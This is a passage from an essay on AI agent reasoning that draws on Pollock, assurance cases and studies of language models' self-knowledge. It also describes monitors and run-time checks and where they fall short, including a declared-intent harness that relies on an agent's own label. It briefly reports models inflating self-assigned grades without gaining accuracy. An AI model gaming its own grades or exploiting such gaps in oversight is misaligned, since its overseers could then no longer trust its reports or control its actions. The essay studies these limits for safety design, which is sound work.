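Some researchers preferred programs that break such ties at random, because an agent has to do something. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, replies that this confuses deciding what to believe with deciding what to do. If two picnic sites seem equally good, picking one at random is fine. If the evidence is evenly balanced between two diseases, and treating the wrong one would make the patient much worse, the doctor should wait. A program that had already settled on one diagnosis could not tell these situations apart. It should record the tie and let the part that chooses actions account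 for it.

Pollock treats the lottery in the same way. One ticket must win, so the arguments that each of the other tickets will lose combine into an argument that yours will win. All these arguments defeat one another, so you should conclude only that your ticket will very probably lose.

This treatment only sometimes stops the assistant that deletes folders from concluding that an unopened "-old" folder is empty. If the assistant knows that exactly one of the company's 1,000 "-old" folders contains files, the arguments that each folder is empty defeat one another, and it can't draw that conclusion. But if the 99.9% figure comes from other companies, the assistant doesn't know that any folder here contains files, so nothing defeats the statistical argument and it accepts that the folder is empty.

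The labels also don't reflect how strong each reason is. If Jones is much more reliable than Smith, you should believe Jones. Pollock revised his treatment of strength more than once and admitted that he was not confident OSCAR handled it correctly.

### Why the search can't finish

The labels in the table changed because the assistant read more of the log. They can also change when an agent thinks further about what it has already read. A conclusion that is undefeated by the arguments built so far is justified, but it may lack warrant in Pollock's sense, because further arguments from the same information could defeat it. Ideally, an agent would act only on warranted conclusions, but in general no program can wait until it has identified them.

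A program can't always prove that a conclusion has no defeaters. Suppose it has concluded *P* and must check that logic alone doesn't rule *P* out. It can list the theorems of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", one after another. If "not *P*" is a theorem, it will eventually appear on the list. If it isn't, it will never appear, but Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no program can recognise this in every case. A program that waits for proof that no defeater exists may therefore never accept *P*, even when *P* is warranted.

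OSCAR accepts conclusions provisionally and may later withdraw them. If it receives no new information, the label on each conclusion eventually stops changing, but the program can't detect when this has happened. It will therefore sometimes act on a conclusion that more reasoning would have overturned. Pollock doesn't consider this irrational, since people do the same. The check also hasn't issued a false permit, as defined here, because the claim was justified when the agent acted.

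A designer can make the search finish by using a simpler logic. Pollock thought this crippled other programs, since he wanted a general agent with something like human intelligence. But a simpler logic may be the better choice for a check on one door. A program can look for six kinds of log entry in a fraction of a second. Even a finished search, though, covers only the information the program has. If the technician's note about the wrong sensor is still in someone's inbox, the program won't find it.

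### Change between the check and the act

A claim can also stop being true after the check. Pollock points out that we constantly assume that things stay as they were. To compare two clocks, you look at one and then the other, and assume that the first hasn't changed much in the meantime. He treats this as a defeasible inference whose strength declines with time. If *ρ* is the probability that a state lasts from one minute to the next, the probability that it holds *n* minutes later is

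½ + ½(2*ρ* − 1)^*n*.

With *ρ* = 0.99, a door that was locked at the time of the check has a 91% chance of being locked ten minutes later and a 65% chance an hour later. These probabilities hold if changes in either direction are equally likely and each minute is independent of the others. The designer should therefore have the assistant read the sensor again just before it sends the guard home, which shortens the delay between the check and the action but doesn't eliminate it.

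Evidence that something has changed in the meantime defeats the inference altogether. If your neighbour's house was white last week but he painted it blue yesterday, you should expect it to be blue tomorrow. Wednesday's repair defeats the argument from Monday's fault in the same way.

An agent's facts can all be up to date while the assumptions it uses to interpret them no longer apply. In *Epi-Logic*, Wetzk (September 2026) proposed a run-time check for this problem. The check requires the designer to write down the agent's frame of interpretation, which Wetzk calls a schema. The schema lists the quantities the agent observes, what it expects of them, the conditions under which the schema applies, limits the agent must never cross, and records such as when someone last validated the schema.

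In an invented example, the building assistant has an "ordinary weekday" schema, under which everyone except the guard should have left by eight. The schema applies only if the calendar shows no evening event. One Friday there is a concert. The back door is locked and the sensor works, but sending the guard home would leave 200 visitors unsupervised. A monitor separate from the assistant would find the event in the calendar and respond in proportion. It could restrict what the assistant may do alone, refer the decision to a person, or switch to an already validated "evening event" schema. In Pollock's terms, a failed condition is an undercutting defeater for every inference that relies on the schema.

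The monitor also combines seven kinds of mismatch into a score, but keeps outdated knowledge, failed conditions and crossed limits out of it so that good results elsewhere can't compensate for them. At least one of its sources must be independent of the agent, because otherwise the agent and its monitor could drift from the facts together. Wetzk also holds that only a relevant change makes knowledge invalid, not the passage of time alone. That is compatible with Pollock's formula, because an agent that can't observe what happened in the meantime has to treat elapsed time as evidence that something may have changed.

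Nobody has tested the proposal in the paper. Wetzk calls it conceptual and offers eight propositions that experiments could refute. It assumes that checking a schema's conditions is easier than doing the task itself. This is plausible for the concert, since reading a calendar takes one query. But a party that nobody entered in the calendar violates no written condition, and Wetzk acknowledges that only evidence can show whether the conditions capture when a schema really applies.

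### The decision to deploy a system

Engineers ask a similar question about whole systems, such as the software that shuts down a reactor. In the nuclear, rail and car industries, among others, they write an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) hold such a case to a standard from epistemology called indefeasibility. The people responsible must have dealt with every doubt they have identified and be sure that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts always remain, but the people responsible must have examined them and consciously accepted them.

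The case is a tree whose top is the main claim, such as "the shutdown system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand". Arguments connect the main claim to narrower claims, and each claim at the bottom rests on evidence, such as a test report.

Engineers accept a claim at the bottom once the weight of its evidence passes a threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a high probability for the claim given the evidence isn't enough, because the evidence must also distinguish the claim from its denial. One measure they recommend compares how likely the evidence *e* would be if the claim *c* were true and if it were false:

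(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)).

Suppose a door sensor is stuck and always reports "locked". The probability of that report is 1 whether or not the door is locked, so the measure is 0. If the door is locked on 99% of nights, the probability that it is locked given the report is still 0.99, and a check based on that probability would accept the report even though it gives no information about the door. For a working sensor that reports "locked" for 98% of locked doors and 2% of unlocked ones, the measure is 0.96. Bloomfield and Rushby advise using "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers in most cases, because the main benefit comes from asking how the same evidence could have arisen if the claim were false.

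Their main example shows this benefit. An analyst wants to infer that a system is reliable because it passed a certain number of tests. But an unreliable system would also eventually pass that many if nobody counted its failures. The analyst therefore has to claim that the system passed them all in succession and that nobody observed any other failures.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply the measure more harshly to the test oracle, the means of judging whether each test result is correct. Engineers validated the oracle against the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed a little. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that this evidence is worth nothing without further information. That goes too far, since the validation would probably have exposed an oracle that was bad at judging the unchanged requirements. But it doesn't cover the changed requirements, which is a good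 reason to ask for more evidence.

### Steps without gaps

In many assurance cases, the narrower claims only make the broader one likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to entail it, so that nobody can accept the narrower claims and still doubt the broader one. For instance, the claim that a testing process is sound might rest on three others: the oracle is sound, the procedure is sound, and the engineers tested the software that will actually run. These three don't entail it, because the testing could have gone wrong in some other way. The step becomes deductive when the engineers add a side claim that there is no other way, and this claim needs its own evidence. While a case is incomplete, a tool can insert a side claim that is only a placeholder for something missing.

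This doesn't remove any doubt. "These are the only threats" means that no other defeater exists, and the evidence for it is that people looked and found none. It does give the doubt a place in the tree, where a reviewer can ask who looked and how.

Engineers also have to record the defeaters they find and how they answered them, much as safety engineers keep a log of hazards. A second team can write a countercase, arguing that the main claim is false, to reduce confirmation bias. The second team has an easier job because it needs only one strong defeater.

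Bloomfield and Rushby assess confidence in an argument separately from its soundness. If every step is deductive and the claims at the bottom are independent, confidence in the main claim is the product of the confidence in each bottom claim. Pollock rejects this way of measuring justification. He imagines a pollster who asks 100 people which of two products they prefer and is 99% sure that she recorded each answer correctly. If her errors are independent, the probability that all 100 records are correct is about 0.37, yet Pollock thinks she is clearly justified in reporting her tally that 79 people preferred product A.

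She may be justified in reporting it, since a total of 78 or 80 would serve her readers nearly as well. A safety case is different because one false claim about a reactor can cause an accident. A check that used only Pollock's labels would pass a plan with 100 slightly doubtful premises as readily as a plan with only one. The plan as a whole therefore also needs a probability test.

### Checking a case with a logic program

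Assurance cases can be very long, and people write them in ordinary language. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) translates parts of them into a logic program. The person writing the case first breaks each statement into an object, a property and an environment. For example, "The ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment" ascribes the property "fit for purpose" to a drone's software. A program then converts the whole tree of statements into rules, and a reasoning engine called s(CASP) works backwards from the main claim to check whether it follows. If it doesn't, the engine reports why.

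A program for the door could have two rules:

- The door is locked if the sensor reports "locked" and the program can't prove that the sensor is faulty.
- The sensor is faulty if the log records a miscalibration and the program can't prove that anyone has recalibrated it since.

Given Monday's entry alone, the program proves that the sensor is faulty and can't prove that the door is locked. Given Wednesday's entry too, it proves that the door is locked. The program treats a claim as false if it fails to prove it, which logic programmers call negation as failure. The weakness is that the program can't distinguish a month in which nobody kept the log from a month without faults. The engine also has a stricter negation, which requires proof that the claim is false. The designer could use it to require a recent test showing that the sensor works, and the assistant would then ask for help more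 often.

Murugesan and colleagues illustrate what they want to automate with the example of a father deciding whether Tim, a college student, is a safe enough driver to take his son to a football game. The case includes the claim that Tim has had no accidents, but one of his testimonials mentions a minor one. His licence is from another state, and nothing in the case concerns the condition of his car. A program can find the contradiction and the mismatch between states once someone has entered these facts in the right form. It can detect the missing information about the car only if a rule requires a claim about the car. Language models can help extract the objects and properties, but Murugesan and colleagues describe that support as limited so far.

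### When to stop looking

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners about how they assess such cases. The most common methods were review (often by peers), searching for defeaters, and comparing the case with checklists. The practitioners preferred methods without numbers and had concerns about numerical ones. The obstacles they named included the extra work, a lack of guidance, and results that depended on who interpreted them. The researchers drew the sample from their own professional networks, so it may not be typical.

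Their concerns about numbers have some support. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway of twelve proposals for calculating confidence in an assurance case. Graydon and Holloway got implausible results from all twelve by slightly changing the proposals' own examples.

Diemert and colleagues describe a simple measure that counts the defeaters engineers have found and how many they have resolved. It makes a poor stopping rule. A team that found three defeaters and resolved them all has a perfect record, while a team that resolved 48 of the 50 it found does not, although the second team probably searched much harder.

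Experts also disagree about what resolving a defeater achieves. Some hold that it only returns the argument to where it stood before the objection, while others give the argument some extra credit. Pollock's labels fit the first view, since the claim about the door has the same label after Wednesday's entry as it had at the start. But finding no defeater can be evidence for the argument, depending on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a serious defeater exists. If a search that would find it 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, the chance is still 0.18/0.98, or about 18%, even though "no defeater found" describes both searches.

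The same figures give a stopping rule. Suppose overlooking a defeater wastes 100 minutes on average, and another search takes 1 minute and finds half of the defeaters that remain. On average, the search saves 50 minutes times the chance that a defeater remains, so it is worthwhile if that chance is above 2%. After the thorough search, the chance is still slightly above 2%, so the agent should search once more. If that search also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1.2% and the agent should stop.

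The hard part is knowing how good the search is. A designer can estimate this by planting known problems, such as false entries in a test copy of the log, and counting how many the search finds. Real problems may be harder to find than planted ones, so the estimate will tend to be too high.

### Who does the searching

Whether an objection is found also depends on who is looking. In *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, Pollock describes an agent whose practical goals determine which questions it thinks about. This saves effort, but he warns that an agent that can direct its own thinking may ignore difficulties, as scholars are tempted to do with their own theories. An assistant whose goal is to send the guard home may look for evidence that the door is locked without checking the maintenance log.

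A second searcher helps if it looks in different places. Comparing the two searchers' lists also gives a rough estimate of what both have missed, by a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one searcher finds 12 defeaters, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second searcher found half of the first's defeaters, so it probably found about half of all there are, and the total is about 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. This assumes that the searchers work independently and that all the defeaters are equally easy to find. Two copies of one language model would probably overlook the same things, so their lists would overlap heavily and make the search seem almost complete.

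A search can also turn up objections that should not count. Under Pollock's rules, any argument for a defeater counts until something defeats it, so a vandal who forged an entry about a faulty sensor could stop the assistant from acting. This would be a false refusal if the assistant had good reason to distrust the entry but no rule for using that reason. The designer can require defeaters to come from a trusted source, but a strict requirement would also exclude true warnings from strangers.

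This check is weaker than the original idea. Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed in 1969 that knowledge is justified true belief that no true information would defeat, whether or not anyone has that information. The woman who relied on the hacked railway timetable would pass a check for known objections, but she fails this condition because the truth about the hacker would defeat her belief. Bloomfield and Rushby come closer than Pollock to the stronger idea, since they require people to be sure that no credible doubts remain, but that confidence still depends on the search people have carried out.

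Defenders of the check can reply that reviewers can criticize a recorded search. If a record shows that the engineers considered the oracle, the procedure and the software version, a reviewer can point out that they never asked whether the requirements had changed. A confidence of 0.97 alone would not let her find that omission. This reply is strong when the decision is whether to deploy a reactor's software, because reviewers may have months to raise objections before anyone relies on it. But the building assistant acts within seconds, so the guard has gone home by the time anyone reads its record. A reviewer who finds that the assistant never opened the log can still make it do so the next night.

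## Letting an agent's judgment of its own reasoning block its conclusions

The building assistant looked for objections about a sensor and a log, but an objection can also concern the agent's own reasoning. Some agents review their work before acting on it, and a designer could make them withdraw every conclusion the review rejects. Agolli (2026) calls this rule the veto in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* He argues that it can make an agent worse at telling sound reasoning from unsound, even if its reviews are usually right.

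### Believing what you judge unjustified

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of a pilot named Aisha, who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport. She then realises she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can impair people's reasoning without their noticing. The gauges and maps are first-order evidence, because they bear directly on how far she can fly. Her altitude is higher-order evidence, because it bears on whether her calculation was sound. If she stays confident about the fuel while judging that her confidence is probably irrational, she exhibits epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while judging that the belief isn't justified.

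Agolli's main example is an agent that examines a software library and concludes, by a sound inference from the code, that an attacker could use it to run forbidden commands. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't identify a mistake. The warning is wrong in this case, but the agent can't know that. The agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment, the part of it that judges whether its conclusions are justified, but still believes that the library is vulnerable.

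A language model isn't akratic merely because it asserts a claim under one prompt and calls it unjustified under another. Agolli would also want to see the agent use the claim as a premise in later reasoning, and use the negative judgment to decide what to check and how to word its report. But his argument about design applies even if the assertion and the judgment are just outputs of different processes.

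### Three views of what should give way

Many philosophers think that a rational agent is never akratic, meaning that it never holds a belief it judges to be unjustified. That alone doesn't tell an agent in this conflict whether to give up the belief or the judgment.

On defeat views, the agent should give up the belief, because the warning removes the justification that the code provided, much as an undercutting defeater does. The main argument for these views is that an agent allowed to keep its conclusion could reason, "The library is vulnerable, so the warning must be misleading this time." It could dismiss every warning with this kind of reasoning, which philosophers call bootstrapping.

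On the right-reason view, which Michael Titelbaum defends, the agent should give up its judgment against its own reasoning and keep the conclusion. The code does support the conclusion, and on this view no one can rationally hold a false belief about what rationality requires. The view is hard to turn into a check, because an agent that had reasoned badly could be just as sure that it had reasoned well.

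Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and others defend level-splitting views, on which the agent doesn't have to give up either the belief or the judgment that the belief is unjustified. The code can justify the belief while the warning justifies the judgment, so an akratic agent can be rational.

The veto always makes the agent give up the belief, so a designer who adopts it sides with the defeat views. The dispute also affects how to count a check's errors. Suppose the veto makes the agent withdraw its finding about the library. On the right-reason and level-splitting views, this is a false refusal, because the code still justified the finding. On a defeat view, it is not an error unless the agent had further evidence that countered the warning.

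### Why deferring usually pays

A designer can defend the veto without settling this dispute. If most warnings are right and the agent can't tell which ones, it does better by giving up every conclusion it is warned about than by keeping them all. It would do better still by giving up only the conclusions whose warnings are right, but Lasonen-Aarnio argues that people normally can't do this. She compares them to climbers who double-check their equipment. To double-check only after making a mistake, a climber would have to be sensitive to a mistake she had failed to notice.

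Agolli replies that this may not hold for artificial agents. The process that decides which conclusions to keep might use an internal signal of sound reasoning that the agent's self-assessment can't access. He calls an agent dissociated if it has such a signal but its self-assessment can access neither the signal nor a record of how well the agent's decisions to keep conclusions have turned out. A dissociated agent could resist misleading warnings more often than accurate ones without being able to judge that it was justified in doing so.

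### A thousand warned cases

Suppose an agent reaches 1,000 conclusions and the evaluator warns it about all of them. The warning is accurate for the 900 that came from unsound reasoning and misleading for the 100 that came from sound reasoning. The agent keeps a conclusion only when the internal signal is present, which it is for 95 of the sound conclusions and 45 of the unsound ones.

The self-assessment uses a different cue, such as a favourable result from an imperfect test of the inference. When the cue is present, 40 of 60 conclusions are sound, so the self-assessment approves. When it is absent, only 60 of 940 are sound, so it rejects. Agolli distributes the cases as follows:

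| Internal signal | Self-assessment's cue | Sound | Unsound | Agent's decision | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 | Keep | Approve |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 | Keep | Reject |
| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 | Give up | Approve |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 | Give up | Reject |

Keeping a sound conclusion earns 1 point, keeping an unsound one loses 1, and giving up either kind scores 0. An agent that gives up all 1,000 conclusions scores 0, and one that keeps them all scores −800. The agent that follows its signal keeps 95 sound and 45 unsound conclusions and scores 50.

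The self-assessment is right 920 times, approving 40 sound conclusions and rejecting 880 unsound ones. But the agent had already given up 836 of those unsound conclusions, so vetoing them changes nothing. The veto makes a difference only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. In those cases, it removes 44 unsound conclusions and 57 sound ones, which lowers the score from 50 to 37.

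The self-assessment does so badly on the 101 disputed cases because the agent's disagreement with it is evidence that the conclusion is sound. The agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, and the signal is much more common in sound cases. The disputed cases therefore contain most of the sound conclusions that the self-assessment wrongly rejects, so a reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't show how accurate it is when it overrules someone.

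The example is less surprising than the figure of 920 suggests, since a self-assessment that rejected everything would be right 900 times. The agent's own decisions also match the soundness of the reasoning 950 times, so the veto lets a less accurate process override a more accurate one. The result reverses with a weaker signal. If the signal were present in 85% of sound cases and 15% of unsound ones, the agent would keep 85 sound and 135 unsound conclusions and score −50, so it would do better to give up everything. Because unsound cases are nine times as common, keeping conclusions beats giving them all up only if the signal is more than nine times as likely in a sound case as in an unsound one. In Agolli's example it is 19 times as likely.

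Agolli also proves, more generally, that relying on the self-assessment alone is sure to be harmless, however one weighs the two kinds of error, only if the information that guides the agent's decisions adds nothing to what the self-assessment already contains.

### Checking instead of withdrawing

The rejections are still informative. Of the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 that the self-assessment rejects are unsound, compared with 1 of the 39 it approves. Agolli therefore proposes that a rejection should send a conclusion for verification, and should force the agent to withdraw it only if there is evidence that forced withdrawal makes the agent better at separating sound reasoning from unsound. He calls this principle Comparative Authority.

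Suppose the agent also reports its conclusions to other investigators. A sound report earns 1 point and an unsound one loses 1. Verifying a conclusion first deducts 0.2 points and always shows whether it is sound. If the agent reports all 140 conclusions unchecked, it scores 50. If the veto blocks the 101 disputed conclusions, it scores 37. If the agent instead verifies those 101 and reports the other 39 unchecked, it scores (57 − 20.2) + 37 = 73.8. Verifying all 140 would score 67, because checking the 39 approved conclusions would deduct another 7.8 points and catch only one unsound conclusion.

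The agent can get this result without remaining akratic. If its self-assessment had access to the signal, the agent would learn that 57 of the 101 disputed conclusions are sound and would approve them. It would keep the same conclusions without conflict and could still mark those 101 for verification. Agolli accepts this and recommends giving the self-assessment access to the signal while preserving its independent tests. The example shows the value of keeping both sources of information, and akrasia is only a side effect of keeping them apart.

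### When a wrong act costs more

These scores give a mistake the same weight as a success, which is rarely right for acts such as deleting files. If a right act gains 1 point and a wrong one loses *L*, acting on all 101 disputed conclusions without checking scores 57 − 44*L*, while the veto scores 0. The veto is therefore better when *L* is more than 57/44, or about 1.3. The threshold formula for acting on a probability gives the same result, since each disputed conclusion has a 56% chance of being sound.

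Verifying the disputed conclusions scores 57 − 20.2 = 36.8 whatever *L* is, because no wrong act gets through. This beats acting unchecked once *L* is more than about 0.46. It also beats the veto as long as verifying a conclusion costs less than 0.56 points. For all 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, the scores are:

| Loss from a wrong act | Act on all 140 | Veto the disputed 101 | Verify the disputed 101 | Verify all 140 |
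|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 37 | 73.8 | 67 |
| 2 | 5 | 36 | 72.8 | 67 |
| 10 | −355 | 28 | 64.8 | 67 |
| 600 | −26,905 | −562 | −525.2 | 67 |

When the loss is above 7.8, even the approved conclusions are worth verifying. In the earlier example of permanently erasing a folder, the ratio was 600, so the one unsound conclusion among the 39 outweighs the combined gains from the other 38.

All this assumes verification never fails. If it misses 5% of unsound conclusions, verifying the disputed ones scores 36.8 − 2.2*L*, so the veto is better once *L* is more than about 17. With *L* at 600, verification beats the veto only if it misses fewer than about 1 in 700 unsound conclusions. For an irreversible act, a designer without a nearly perfect test should therefore let the self-assessment block the act. This is compatible with Agolli's view that a negative self-assessment can have more authority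 over risky action than over belief. The agent can keep believing that the library is vulnerable but wait before it shuts down the servers that use it.

### Do models know more about their errors than they report?

Agolli's argument depends on agents having a good internal signal that they can't use when assessing themselves. Several studies are relevant to whether language models are like this, but none tests it directly.

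Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of four small models to predict whether each model's answers were correct. They compared the probes with asking the model whether its answer was true, and scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. On trivia questions answered by Mistral-7b-instruct, the best probe scored 0.85 and asking the model scored 0.74. On maths problems, the scores were 0.92 and 0.60. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they had learned from labelled answers and the model had no such training for its self-reports.

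The probes also worked poorly on unfamiliar kinds of task, rarely beating a measure based on the model's output probabilities. But using a probe to choose among 30 of a model's answers to the same question raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of error. The models thus contained information about the right answer that they had not used when answering.

Other experiments show that models use some of this information when someone challenges them. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer and the advice contradicted it, the model usually switched if its initial confidence, measured from output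 probabilities, was below a threshold and usually didn't if it was above. The threshold was 0.77 for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 0.92 for 60% and 0.96 for 70%.

So an internal signal does affect which answers the model keeps when challenged, but the model used it badly. Gemma should have ignored an adviser who is right half the time on a choice between two options, because that advice provides no information. On average, contrary advice changed the model's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have. Whether the model could see its first answer should also have been irrelevant, but it changed that answer in 13% of trials when the answer was visible and 33% when it was hidden.

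*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* provides evidence that internal confidence causes such decisions. As the experimenters steered Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence, the share of questions on which it abstained fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. Other results in the paper fit Agolli's picture less well, because they suggest that the self-reports aren't cut off from the information behind the decisions. In all four models analysed, confidence stated in words helped to predict abstention even after the experimenters controlled for output probabilities. A probe could also partly predict the stated confidence from the same internal state that reflected those probabilities.

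Gemma's internal states also separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, scoring 0.59, about the same as its output probabilities. The signal in Agolli's example would score 0.95.

Models' reports about their internal states are generally unreliable. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. The experiment did not test whether models can report an error. Training may improve models' reports about their internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which light fine-tuning raised detection of this kind of interference to as much as 95.5%, with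 no false alarms.

Even when a model reports doubt, it may not act on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, abstaining would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose up to 100. The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of 51% when the penalty was 10 or more. At a penalty of 10, it should have answered only if it was at least 91% sure. Its decisions matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time.

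This study found a gap between what models reported and what they did, although Agolli cites it as evidence of a gap between what models know and what they report. It also gives the veto some support, because scores on this exam rose for all ten models when the researchers replaced each model's decision with the one its stated confidence implied. The scores still stayed below 0, the score for always abstaining, because the models were overconfident.

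Agolli acknowledges that no study has shown that any current system has the structure his argument needs, in which a signal of sound reasoning guides which conclusions a model keeps after a credible warning but is unavailable to its self-assessment. These experiments measured whether answers were correct, and bad reasoning can produce correct answers. No study has yet measured a signal of sound reasoning. He proposes testing for the structure by changing the signal while holding the warning fixed, and then changing the evaluator's record while holding the signal fixed. In an agent with this structure, changing the signal should affect only which conclusions it keeps, and changing the record should affect only its self-assessment, at least when the signal is strong.

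### Training conclusions and assessments to agree

A developer could reward an agent whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree, instead of using a veto, but a conflict between them doesn't show which is wrong. In another of Agolli's examples, an agent concludes from two ledger entries with the same identifier that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, so the self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it. This conflict looks like the one over the software library, but here the agent should give up its conclusion.

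Agolli compares two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions. In each group, 100 conclusions are sound, the agent keeps 140, and the self-assessment rejects all 1,000. In the first group, 95 of the 140 are sound, so withdrawing all 140 lowers the score from 50 to 0. In the second, only 45 are sound, so withdrawing all 140 raises the score from −50 to 0. A rule that uses only the warnings and the conflicts must treat both groups alike.

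In the original 1,000 cases, training could remove the 101 conflicts by teaching the agent to give up the disputed conclusions, which would lower its score for keeping conclusions from 50 to 37. Or it could teach the self-assessment to approve whatever the agent keeps. The agent would keep the same conclusions but no longer know which ones to verify. Its score for reporting would fall from 73.8 to 67 if it verified everything it kept, or to 50 if it verified nothing. Both changes would remove the conflicts, so the damage would not show up in the reward for resolving them.

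Agolli notes that no study has trained an agent for exactly this kind of agreement, but he cites related evidence of both kinds of damage. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models asked to review their answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Africa and Ting (2025) found that when models' own grades determined their rewards, the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

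Conflict between an agent's self-assessment and its conclusions can also increase when the agent improves. If the auditing agent had at first missed the problem with the identifiers when assessing its reasoning, and then learned to catch it, the agent would become akratic until it also learned to drop the conclusion. Agreement between the two is therefore a poor measure of progress, as it is for an agent's internal predictors. Agolli recommends testing how well the self-assessment separates sound from unsound reasoning on a fixed set of cases kept out of training.

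## Requiring the agent to state its reasons

In Agolli's examples, an agent's self-assessment can't access the internal signal that decides which conclusions the agent keeps. An agent's explanation of an act could miss the real cause in the same way. Some designers still have the software run a command only after the agent has stated its reason. This check can show that the agent gave a reason, and sometimes that the reason is good, but not whether the agent acted for that reason. Epistemologists discuss that question as the basing relation.

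### Having a reason and acting on it

Suppose Maria has a complete listing on her screen showing that a folder is empty. She doesn't read the listing, but deletes the folder on a hunch that it is empty. If a colleague asks why, she can point to the listing, which is excellent evidence, but she would have deleted the folder even without it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* says a belief is based on a reason when someone holds the belief for that reason. Most epistemologists think that a justified belief must be based on a good reason. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, calls a belief merely justifiable when a person has good enough reasons for it but hasn't connected them to it. The same distinction applies to acts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson argued that reasons must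 explain acts by causing them, since a person can have many reasons for an act but do it for only one of them.

Causal accounts of basing hold that a reason must cause the belief, but a belief can also have causes that aren't reasons for it. In an example of Plantinga's, you suddenly see Sylvia, get rattled, spill hot tea on your leg and come to believe that your leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped to cause this belief, but it isn't your evidence for it. Kevin McCain (2012) replies that only direct causes count. He identifies causes by intervention, so that, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Maria's listing fails this test, because removing it would not change her belief.

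Doxastic accounts hold that a person bases a belief on a reason if they believe the reason is a good one. Keith Lehrer's example of a superstitious lawyer supports them. The lawyer reads the cards and comes to believe that his client is innocent of the last of eight murders. He then finds a complicated argument that proves it, and he recognises that the argument is sound. But the crimes are so grisly that he wants to blame one person for all of them, and only his faith in the cards can overcome that wish. Lehrer thinks the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagrees, because the lawyer holds the belief only because of the cards. A designer who agrees with Lehrer can learn something about what an agent's belief is based on from the reason it states, but one who agrees with Goldman needs to find out whether the agent would have held the belief without that reason.

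### A coding agent that must declare its intent

Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, present a coding agent that can't run a command without declaring what kind of act it is and why. The declaration has two parts, a type from a fixed list of seven and a reason in ordinary words:

| Type | What the agent declares that it is doing |
|---|---|
| collect-info | Looking at something without changing it |
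| test-hypothesis | Running an experiment on a belief it holds |
| change-state | Making a lasting change that is part of the task |
| verify | Repeating a known check to confirm finished work |
| setup | Installing or preparing something the work needs |
| revert | Undoing an earlier change that proved wrong |
| cleanup | Removing its own temporary files |

Suppose the agent has to repair a program that calculates late fees. It proposes to run the program, declares the type "collect-info", and gives the reason "See which fees the program produces before I change it." The harness, which is the software that carries out the model's commands, then goes through five steps:

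1. It checks the form of the declaration. The type is on the list and there is a reason, so the call passes. If the agent had left out the type or invented one, the harness would have returned an error and run nothing.
2. It runs the command.
3. It records the effects. The program has printed the fees, but it has also overwritten last month's summary file.
4. It compares the effects with the declaration. Collecting information shouldn't change a file, so the two conflict.
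5. It writes the command, the declaration and the effects in a journal.

Only the first step comes before the act, so the old summary is already gone by the time the harness finds the conflict. The harness could also use the type as a guard, for example by holding every "change-state" call until a person approves it. But that relies on the agent's label, and here the agent chose a harmless one, perhaps without knowing that the program would write a file. A designer could make the comparison before the act by running each command on a copy of the files first. This would protect the summary, but emails and payments can't be tested on a copy.

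### One command with two purposes

The agent has to choose the type because the command alone often doesn't determine it. For example, "pytest -q" runs a project's automated tests. If the agent suspects that the program miscounts leap days, it may run the tests expecting one particular failure. It is then testing a hypothesis, and the reason should state the belief and what result would refute it. If the agent has finished the repair and expects every test to pass, the same command is a verification.

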